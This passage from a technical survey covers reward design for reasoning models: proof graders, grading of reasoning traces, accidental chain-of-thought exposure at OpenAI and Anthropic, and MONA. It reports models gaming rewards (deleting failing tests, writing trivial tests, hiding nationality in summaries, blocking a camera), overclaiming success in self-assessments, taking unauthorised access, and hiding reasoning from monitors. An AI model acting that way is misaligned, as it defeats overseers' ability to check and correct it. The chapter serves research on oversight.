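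DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning when it trained R1, but it built one for proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a proof grader, a second grader that checks the first one's criticisms, and a proof writer trained against both. (They call the graders the verifier and the meta-verifier.)

### Training the grader on human scores

The team collected 17,503 problems from the contest archive of Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics website. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0, nearly the same scale that PAPO's judge uses. A sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5.

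The grader reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis of any faults and then gives a score s′. If s is the expert's score, the grader's reward is

$$R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(1-|s'-s|\big)$$

where R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward does not depend on the analysis, so it has the usual weakness of an outcome reward. If the expert gave the n³ − n proof 0.5, a grader that also gives 0.5 earns the full reward even if it wrongly objects to the factorisation. The system later uses these criticisms to revise proofs, so this one would lead the writer to try to repair a correct step.

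### Checking the criticisms

Experts therefore scored a set of the grader's analyses as well, and the team trained the second grader on those scores. It checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported faults are false and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all genuine, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording or its score is wrong. The first grader's reward became

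$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where R_score is the earlier term 1 − |s′ − s| and R_meta is the second grader's score. Because the terms multiply, a correct score supported only by invented faults now earns nothing. (*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which applies the idea to judging images, reports better results from separate training objectives.)

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. But both figures are averages of the second grader's scores, and the first grader was trained to raise those scores. Human graders might find a smaller improvement.

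The second grader doesn't penalise missed faults. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that finds nothing wrong, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Its task is much easier because it only has to check the listed faults. In this reward, only R_score penalises missed faults, and it requires expert scores. When those scores are available, a grader that gives 1 to a worthless proof earns nothing.

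### Rewarding the proof and the self-assessment

The team first rewarded the proof writer with the grader's score alone. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the writer tended to claim success even where the grader easily found faults. The team then required every response to contain a proof Y followed by a self-assessment Z, written in the grader's format and ending in a score s′. The full reward is

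$$R=R_{\text{format}}\,\big(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z\big),\qquad R_Z=\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, and R_Y equals s. R_meta(Z) measures whether the faults in the self-assessment are genuine.

The table applies the formula to proofs of different quality. The first two rows could describe the flawed n³ − n proof, if the grader scores it 0.5.

| Grader's score | Self-assessment | Proof part | Assessment part | Total |
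|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Admits the gap, gives 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Claims a complete proof, gives 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Admits the fatal error, gives 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Claims a complete proof, gives 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Recognises a complete proof, gives 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Reports an invented fault, gives 0.5 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |

Admitting the gap earns 0.12 more reward than hiding it, and repairing it adds another 0.38. A flawed proof can earn at most 0.62, even when the model admits the flaw, while a complete proof earns at least 0.76.

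As with R1's language reward, GRPO's rescaling can give the self-assessment more influence than its weight suggests. Suppose all four proofs of a hard problem score 0 and only one comes with a self-assessment that reports its error. That proof gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single correct answer among four. When the writer can't solve a problem, training therefore pushes it strongly towards reporting that its proof is wrong.

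The reward measures agreement with the grader, so it is only as reliable as the grader. If the grader misses the gap in the n³ − n proof and gives the proof 1, a writer that admits the gap and gives itself 0.5 earns at most 0.88, while one that claims the proof is complete earns 1.00.

The formula can also reward overclaiming when the writer suspects a fault but can't find it. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of containing a fatal error, and the writer would identify the error half the time. If the writer gives itself 0, it earns an expected 0.072 from the assessment part (0.24 × 0.6 × 0.5). If it claims a complete proof, it earns an expected 0.096 (0.24 × 0.4), because the second grader accepts any assessment that reports no faults.

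Shao and colleagues show that the self-assessments are informative. The writer made 32 attempts at each of 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The proofs it rated highest for each problem scored well above the average attempt. However, the team's own grader assigned those scores, and the writer had been trained to predict that grader's scores. The paper doesn't compare training with and without the self-assessment reward.

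### How much human checking remained

As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find, so the team gradually automated the labelling. For each new proof, the grader writes several independent analyses, and the second grader makes several checks of each analysis that reports a fault. The proof gets the lowest score any analysis gave it, if enough analyses with that score pass these checks. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets a score of 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

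In the last two training iterations, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures. They also don't say how many earlier iterations there were, so the share of all labels that came from humans is unknown.

Running more analyses per proof helps only with faults that the grader sometimes detects. If it always misses a certain kind of gap, every proof with that gap gets a 1, and the next grader learns to grade such proofs as complete.

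### Contest results and the search behind them

The contest results depend on a large search at test time. For each problem, the model writes 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses and writes a revised proof for every pair, which gives 512 new proofs per round. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. If every new proof gets 64 analyses, a search that runs all 16 rounds produces more than 8,000 proofs and half a million analyses for one problem.

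Experts graded the proofs that the search ranked highest. The model solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025, for 83.3% of the points, and earned 73.8% at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. Both are gold-medal scores. It also earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human scored 90. The news site The Decoder reports that it scored 99.0% on the basic half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems, and 61.9% on the advanced half, where Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 65.7%.

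Because humans graded these results, they are much stronger evidence than the paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems, where DeepSeek's own grader did the scoring. But the results reflect both training and search, and the paper doesn't separate their effects.

### What later systems kept

According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek reused the proof data and reward method in DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental reasoning model that also reached the gold threshold for IMO 2025. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adopted the search procedure.

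Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, kept the grader but not the self-assessment reward. They first trained SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model, on problems with checkable answers. In a second stage, DeepSeekMath-V2 marked each complete mathematics solution as 1 or 0. They describe this reward as closer to the real goal than an answer check, but say it takes more computation and is easier to exploit. To limit exploitation, they replaced malformed or highly repetitive responses with a fixed fallback answer before grading. With test-time search, SU-01 reached the 35 points needed for gold at IMO 2025.

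Nvidia made the clearest break with the self-assessment reward. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) largely follows DeepSeek's reward but sets the weight on self-assessment to 0 and the other weight to 1, without giving a reason. The team officially entered IMO 2026 with an ensemble of three models. One was trained with this reward, and another had learned by imitation to assess its own proofs and check criticisms. The ensemble used about 4,800 GPU hours, and official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one above the gold cutoff. A strong proof system evidently doesn't need the self-assessment reward, though this result doesn't show whether the reward would have helped.

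### How reliable learned graders are

The Nvidia team measured its graders' mistakes on 300 mostly difficult proofs, using a jury of three other companies' models as the standard. The contest system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements by two models gave it full marks. This rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring full marks from only 14 of the 16 judgements raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted to 17.0%. A search can tolerate the strict rule's mistaken rejections because a rejected proof stays available for revision. Used as a training reward, the strict rule would leave about four in five of these correct proofs unrewarded.

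The three Nvidia models gave full marks in all 24 of their judgements to one proof with an invalid symmetry argument, although an explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion. DeepSeek's automatic labelling would also miss a fault like this, since no analysis would report it. At the contest, Nvidia's graders and the outside jury both put the total at about 32 points. The excess over the official score came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this excess to a blind spot that the models share.

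Graders also still reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 expert-annotated proofs of university-level problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs but only 55.8% for sound reasons, and no other model did better on that stricter measure. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones.

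Kong and colleagues then trained their own grader, rewarding it for sound criticism. A second grader compares each of its analyses with an expert's, so it can penalise missed faults as well as invented ones. This fixes a weakness in DeepSeek's design but requires an expert analysis of every training proof.

Human graders also disagree, but less than models do. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to olympiad problems. Two experts had an agreement score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and larger disagreements lower the score more. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts that closely.

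### Formal proof checkers

Proof assistants such as Lean avoid these grading errors. The writer states the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Lean would reject the flawed n³ − n proof, because an even number isn't necessarily divisible by 6. Like an answer check, Lean returns a pass or fail, but a pass depends on every step.

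Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement. Someone has to translate the problem first, and a bad translation can make it trivial. If the formal version of the n³ − n problem accidentally assumed that n is both even and odd, Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on proving programs correct, describes models that exploit this by writing weak or empty specifications. A developer can prevent that by setting the statements before training, but then needs many accurate translations.

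A pass-or-fail check also gives no partial credit. It rejects a proof with one missing lemma just as it rejects a hopeless one, whereas DeepSeek's grader can give the first proof 0.5. A proof that Lean accepts may still be hard for a person to follow.

Contest scores don't settle which approach is better. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for formal proofs, and its geometry system AlphaGeometry 2 together finished one point below gold at IMO 2024. Seed-Prover, another formal system, solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2. As a training reward, Lean is safer when accurate formal statements exist, because the policy can't raise its reward with a persuasive but invalid step. A learned grader covers the many problems without such statements, and formalizing a sample of the proofs could reveal faults it consistently misses. *LeanPRM* (2026) combines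 the two approaches by using Lean to ground step-level supervision of natural-language proofs.

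## Judging the reasoning for conduct while rewarding the result

A correct step can still belong to an unacceptable plan. Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the model writes in its trace that deleting the one failing test would make the rest pass. The inference is sound, so a PRM that checks validity shouldn't penalize it, but a grader that checks for bad conduct should. In the mask problem, by contrast, the step "There are 2 days in a day" is false but not dishonest or harmful.

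A conduct grade rates whether the intentions or content expressed in a trace are acceptable. It is harder to constrain than PAPO's correctness grades, because an answer check can confirm that the final answer is correct but not that the model had good intentions. DeepSeek used a conduct grade when it trained R1. OpenAI's policy is not to apply graders to reasoning traces.

### R1's safety reward

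DeepSeek sorted the general requests in R1's last training stage into a helpfulness set and a safety set, each with its own reward model. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses in which one was better than the other. The safety model learned to classify responses individually, using 106,000 prompts with responses that the team had collected and labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the safety model scored the reasoning as well as the summary to catch risks, biases and harmful content that arise while R1 is writing.

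The choice makes a difference when the trace and the summary disagree. Suppose R1 writes four responses to a harmful request, and the reward is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Trace | Final summary | Reward on the whole response | Reward on the summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | +1 | +0.58 |
| Harmless | Harmless | +1 | +0.58 |
| Harmful | Harmless | −1 | +0.58 |
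| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1.73 |

If the reward covered only the summary, training would reinforce the harmful trace in the third row, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. For the same reason, the helpfulness reward affects R1's reasoning even though it covers only the summary.

DeepSeek's approach makes sense if users read the traces. Harmful instructions do the same damage in a trace as in an answer, so a refusal at the end doesn't help much. But a developer can also deal with this after training by showing users a filtered summary instead of the trace.

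### Keeping traces away from graders

OpenAI treats the trace mainly as evidence, which its researchers and automated monitors read during training and deployment to detect misbehaviour. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI measures this during training and again before deployment.

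OpenAI's general reason for its policy is that, under enough pressure, a model may learn to leave objectionable reasoning out of its trace but keep the behaviour. The policy covers any direct grading of traces during reinforcement learning, not only grading for conduct, so it would also exclude R1's language-consistency reward. It would exclude PAPO's grades too if a developer applied them to a reasoning model's trace.

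OpenAI restated the practice in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, where it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run and offers initial guidelines for it. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not deployment, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

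A developer who follows this rule can still penalise bad conduct that shows in a model's actions. For example, a grader can detect that a test file is missing without reading the model's reasoning for deleting it. OpenAI's guidelines recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments.

Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a small group of customers in April 2026. Early internal use had shown the model working around obstacles in destructive ways and taking access it hadn't been given. The company added training tasks that penalised this behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), these tasks gave no reward for completing the work, because such a reward could have encouraged less visible versions of the same behaviour. This kept the conduct and outcome signals in separate tasks instead of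 adding them together.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own policy by letting graders see reasoning traces in some training runs. The graders were language models whose scores fed into the reward. The affected runs were for released models, namely GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found the errors when it scanned past runs with a new automated system. They didn't affect GPT-5.5.

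Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed a draft of OpenAI's analysis. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* gives the affected share for GPT-5.4 Thinking as 1.5% of trajectories, or complete attempts at a task. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) It also describes what OpenAI tested:

- Effect on the graders: OpenAI compared graders that saw the trace with graders that didn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders without the trace whose prompts differed slightly.
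- Effect on the models: a monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- Effect of larger doses: in separate experiments, various amounts of reinforcement learning on traces failed to change properties such as how confident a trace sounds. All but one experiment had more affected samples than any of the released models.

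OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but says it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure on reasoning traces would reduce monitorability, so it kept the policy.

Redwood mostly agreed. It judged that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. Its main reservation was that the tests could miss a small effect. If two graders disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ, another 1% of disagreement caused by the trace would be hard to detect. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, 1% of the affected 1.5% is 1.5 trajectories in 10,000. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood supposes it might have, the trace could have changed the reward on up to 1.5 billion tokens' worth of attempts. OpenAI treats the real scale as commercially sensitive.

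A small change in a score can also have a large effect on training if the method rescales rewards within each group, as GRPO does. A point lost for one remark in a trace can then count as much as a wrong answer. The same can happen with R1's language-consistency reward.

The monitorability score could also miss a change in rare behavior. Redwood describes a hypothetical case in which a model mentions worrying goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader marks down only those. Those trajectories would make up 15 in every million (the review gives a figure ten times too high). If the statements disappeared, the score might not change. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed such statements at about 3%. OpenAI staff told Redwood they considered its scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

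Even in that case, Redwood expects that traces would reveal most attempts at damaging actions. Developers would lose evidence about the model's general inclinations, which they also need when they train its successors. Redwood adds that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

### Anthropic's repeated exposures

A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a similar error. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, the code that computes rewards had access to the reasoning trace. The affected tasks were graphical interface use, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's review of OpenAI's analysis applies the 8% to all three models, but Anthropic's document gives it only for Mythos Preview.

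Anthropic revised its estimates in August and added newer models. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the new figures from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The table compares them with OpenAI's figure. Its last column gives the chance that a random sample of 100 episodes would contain at least one with an exposed trace.

| Model | Share of episodes exposed | Chance of one in a sample of 100 |
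|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% (April estimate: about 8%) | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

The true shares for the Claude models may be higher. Anthropic acknowledges that it found more sources of exposure after it thought it had removed almost all of them.

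An earlier Redwood Research post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, criticised two previous cases of this pattern. In one, a separate error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. In the other, graders could see Opus 4's traces, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid that. Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random inputs to the reward code. The table supports this for Mythos Preview but not for the models with much smaller shares. For those, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes.

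In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own traces away from graders, shortly before OpenAI's disclosure. Outsiders evidently can't tell whether a developer is following such a policy, and OpenAI itself didn't know until it built a tool to check.

In April, Anthropic said it didn't know whether the exposure had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. By August, according to thezvi's paraphrase, the company believed the exposure had substantially damaged the model's monitorability, though it saw no evidence that the traces had become less faithful. The damage appeared in SHADE-Arena, an evaluation that gives a model a secret side task and measures how often it completes the task undetected. On attempts with long traces, that rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%.

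That result is less reassuring than OpenAI's, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the exposure. Mythos Preview was also far more capable than Opus 4.6, and a more capable model may be better at keeping a secret regardless of how it was trained. Anthropic would need to compare Mythos Preview with a copy trained without the error.

### What the accidents can show about deliberate grading

OpenAI's results are evidence that a small amount of accidental grading needn't cause a large, easily measured loss of monitorability, but they don't justify deliberate grading. A grader that sees the trace by accident has presumably been told to judge something else, such as the quality of the answer, and the trace only occasionally changes its score. A conduct grader is told to penalise misconduct in the trace, so the trace affects the reward far more often.

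By Redwood's upper estimate, the trace changed the reward in 1.5 of every 10,000 trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If a grade of the trace determined the reward in every trajectory, the trace would affect the reward about 6,700 times as often. Deliberate schemes can be narrower than that. DeepSeek, for example, used its safety reward only for safety prompts, and only in the last 400 steps. But even a modest scheme could apply far more pressure than OpenAI's accidental grading did, and there's no reason to assume that the effect would grow in proportion.

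Anthropic's percentages are even harder to interpret, because they measure how often the reward code had access to a trace, not how often the trace changed the reward. Code that runs a program's tests might ignore the trace. In some of Anthropic's cases, the code passed the trace to a preference model, which is trained to predict which responses people would prefer, so the trace could have affected the score. Training could therefore have put very different pressure on the reasoning of two models with the same percentage.

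The accidents also can't show what happens when grading continues over several generations of models. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, and some of its older models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic says this is the main indirect pressure it knows of on Mythos Preview's traces. A habit learned from deliberate grading could be passed on in the same way, even after the developer stopped grading. Comparing a new model with its predecessor might then show no change because both had the habit.

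Hiding traces from graders doesn't remove all pressure on the traces either. Redwood notes that rewards based only on a model's outputs can change how it reasons, as R1's helpfulness reward could. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, suspects that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, largely because of this indirect pressure. He doesn't think the accidental exposures are the main cause.

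A direct test would train several copies of one model, using a conduct grader on a different share of the episodes for each copy and on none for one of them. Redwood has asked OpenAI for a version of this test aimed at rarer properties, such as how often a model mentions misaligned inclinations. The test would need to measure the models' actions as well as their traces, because fewer objectionable statements could mean either that the model had improved or that its traces had become less informative.

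## Optimising one step at a time with approval of its consequences: MONA

A grader can penalise a model for deleting a failing test only if someone thought to check for missing tests. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method meant to prevent cheating that nobody thought to check for. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains each action on its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of where the action is likely to lead. Later rewards don't affect how the action is reinforced. The overseer can be a person or a model, and judges the action without seeing how the task turns out. Farquhar and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, published the peer-reviewed version at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

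### The two objectives

A step in MONA is one action, such as a chat response or a web request, after which the policy receives a reward or new information. Suppose the policy takes action a_t at step t, and the task ends at step T. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA value the action as follows:

$$J_{\text{ordinary}}(a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r_j\Big]\qquad\qquad J_{\text{MONA}}(a_t)=r^{I}_t+r^{A}_t$$

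Here r_j is the reward at step j, γ is the discount factor, r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. Ordinary training can also include approval in each r_j, but it adds up the rewards from all the steps that follow, so they can reinforce an earlier action. To use MONA, a developer splits each finished attempt into single-step episodes and then applies the usual policy update.

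The model that has to make a program pass its tests takes two actions. It first either inspects the faulty function or deletes the failing test, and neither earns an immediate reward. It then submits the program, which earns a reward of 1 if all remaining tests pass. They pass 60% of the time after an inspection and always after a deletion, although the program is still broken after a deletion. The overseer gives the inspection an approval of 0.3 because it looks useful, and gives the deletion 0 because the overseer doesn't see how deleting the test would help. The table shows the values without discounting.

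| First action | Approval | Expected final reward | Ordinary objective | MONA objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the function | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Delete the failing test | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Ordinary training reinforces the deletion, while MONA reinforces the inspection. For MONA to do this, the overseer only had to find the deletion less promising, even without recognising it as cheating. In ordinary training, the gap in approval would have to exceed 0.4 to offset what the deletion adds to the final reward, and a developer who hasn't spotted the cheat can't know that the gap must be that large. If the overseer rated both actions the same, MONA would favour neither, and the model would keep whatever tendency it started with.

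Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of cheat multi-step reward hacking, because it takes at least two steps that only work together. They prove that a policy trained with MONA has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad action look good.

### Three test settings

The team built three settings in which a multi-step cheat was possible, and gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards in each.

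| Setting | Early steps and their reward | Later reward | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write ten tests; a language model scores whether they are valid and correct | Share of those tests that the model's own code passes | Write trivial tests |
| Loan review | Summarise an application; a monitor penalises references to nationality | Whether the decision, based only on the summary, matches the data | Hide nationality in the summary |
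| Grid world | Push boxes around; approval reflects progress towards the intended result | 1 for each box pushed into a hole | Block the camera that ends the task after one box |

In the programming setting, ordinary training taught Gemini 1.5 Flash to cheat within about 500 training steps. When asked to sort a list, for example, the model wrote the same test ten times, with the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model simply sorted the list. Ordinary training earned the higher measured reward, but MONA did much better on hidden, high-quality tests. (The paper plots these scores over ten runs per method without stating final values. The team had also told the model to act as a bad programmer, since it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.)

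The language model that scored the tests may be part of the reason MONA avoided trivial ones. Its instructions covered only validity and correctness, and a trivial test can be both valid and correct. In an interview with Filan (2025), co-author David Lindner said that the scoring model probably also gave higher scores to thorough tests, and that the team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. He expects that a model trained with MONA would avoid trivial tests even then, because nothing would push it towards them. Filan was less sure, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write.

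The loan data were synthetic. Nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model averaged about 0.4, while the model given ordinary training came close to 1. The monitor rarely flagged either model's summaries. But when the team changed the nationality on otherwise identical applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's stayed about the same.

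The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but described the same figures as leaving an English applicant very little disposable income. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still encoded nationality without mentioning it. The hidden signal therefore didn't require pressure from the monitor, and the team suspects the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

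*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study with a similar loan task, also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model learned to base decisions on attributes such as nationality or gender but rarely gave them as reasons. MONA prevented the hidden signal in its own loan setting by not letting the reward for the decision shape the summary. The approval signal contributed little, because the monitor's penalty was almost always zero.

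In the grid world, the agent earned 1 point for pushing in the intended single box and 2 for pushing in both, minus 0.01 per move. On the designers' scale, the second box lost a point, so the cheat was worth 0. With ordinary training the agent learned to block the camera, and with MONA it learned to push in one box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates for the neural network version, taken from the team's released data. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

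### Less accurate foresight

In the grid world, the team could vary how well the overseer predicted the future. They started with a policy that solves the task as intended and based the approval for each action on the reward that this policy would collect afterwards. They then added random noise to the approval.

The agent trained one step at a time failed the task more often when the approval was noisier. Letting it learn from rewards several steps ahead improved its performance but also made cheating more likely. Even with very noisy approval, the team could find a horizon (the number of steps ahead whose rewards count) at which the agent did well without cheating. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task but cheated less than with very noisy approval.

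These results suggest that poor foresight mainly makes the agent less competent, but random noise is a mild test. A real overseer may repeat the same mistake, and an agent trained one step at a time could learn to exploit it. Choosing a horizon is also harder outside a toy setting, because the safe length depends on how many steps a cheat takes, and a developer who doesn't know about the cheat can't know that number. In the grid world, longer horizons stayed safe when blocking the camera took more boxes.

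More accurate foresight can be dangerous if it comes from observing outcomes. In another version of the loan setting, the team had a frozen copy of a model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as approval for the summary. The policy again learned to cheat, by slanting its summaries so that the frozen model decided by nationality.

Approval therefore has to rest on the overseer's own prediction. This rules out progress rewards such as those of Setlur and colleagues, because they score a step using the final answers of sampled continuations. Even a prediction market could be a problem, since traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer can still do a lot of research before judging an action, or ask the model to explain it, although a persuasive explanation gives the model another way to win undeserved approval.

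### Good plans that the overseer can't recognise

Developers can't use MONA to deliberately teach a model a plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer, even if the plan is excellent. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder. An overseer would probably have given it low approval, and under MONA the eventual win couldn't have made up for that.

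In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When a reward only approximates what the developer wants, a baffling plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah consider losing such plans a worthwhile trade-off when training AI systems far more capable than people. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

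The paper also argues that MONA can produce a model that outperforms its overseer, since recognising a good action is often easier than thinking of one. It proves a version of this claim: if the approval for an action equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect after it, the best policy under MONA earns at least as much of the specified reward as the expert does. But the proof assumes that the approval is accurate, and the specified reward may itself be flawed.

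Nobody has measured how much MONA reduces performance on realistic tasks. The three settings used to test it were all deliberately built with a way to cheat, which favours MONA. A better test would be a long task with a reliable reward, where ordinary training has nothing to exploit. When a commenter on the blog post asked for more realistic tests, the team replied that they had tried some but had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. The core team had since moved on to other projects.

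### What can still go wrong within one step

MONA doesn't prevent a cheat that fits into a single step. In the programming setting, the model sometimes wrote code with a separate rule for each test input, which passed the tests without solving the problem. The team removed the incentive for this with a penalty of 0.002 per character of code. They argue that single-step cheats are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, because a single action gives the model fewer ways to undermine its evaluation or reach situations that people don't understand. They advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable damage.

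MONA's effect on a reasoning model depends on what counts as a step. If the model's whole solution to the mask problem is a single step, the reward for answering twelve still reinforces "there are 2 days in a day", just as in ordinary training. A developer could instead treat each sentence as a step. The overseer would then judge the false sentence before seeing the answer, and the answer's reward wouldn't reinforce it. However, a correct answer couldn't reinforce a good first sentence either, so training on the early steps would depend entirely on the overseer's judgement. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with language models had only two steps, so they don't show how well this would work in a long trace.

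The overseer can also approve the first step of a bad plan. Filan raised this with Lindner, citing an objection by Richard Ngo, who had criticised myopic training in 2020. Suppose a model is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest. If the overseer imagines a book that will sell well but doesn't notice that it would be propaganda, the approval reinforces the start of a harmful long-term plan. Lindner generally thinks that a cheating plan would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest one, and that MONA gives the model no later reward for finding such a plan. This makes such plans less likely, but an overseer with predictable blind spots would still reward them.

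The paper acknowledges that MONA does not guarantee that a model won't cheat over multiple steps. A model might find by chance a cheat in which every step looks good, or pursue goals it acquired elsewhere in training. In the grid world, MONA retrained an agent that began by always cheating, which is limited evidence that it can correct existing habits.

### A 2026 extension with learned approval

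In the grid world, the overseer's approval came from a policy that already knew the intended solution. Heath replaced that policy with simple classifiers that predict from each action whether the agent will behave as intended or cheat. The approval was the difference between the two predicted probabilities.

The best version never cheated but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. This version trained for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiments, and most of the results come from single runs. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or start cheating. Heath only partially replicates the comparison of ordinary training with the original MONA, because he uses the released results of the neural network runs instead of repeating them.

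The classifiers also need examples of cheating to learn from. Those are easy to identify in a grid world with a known cheat, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise the cheat.

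## Rewarding how a task is divided: from book summaries to Kimi K2.5

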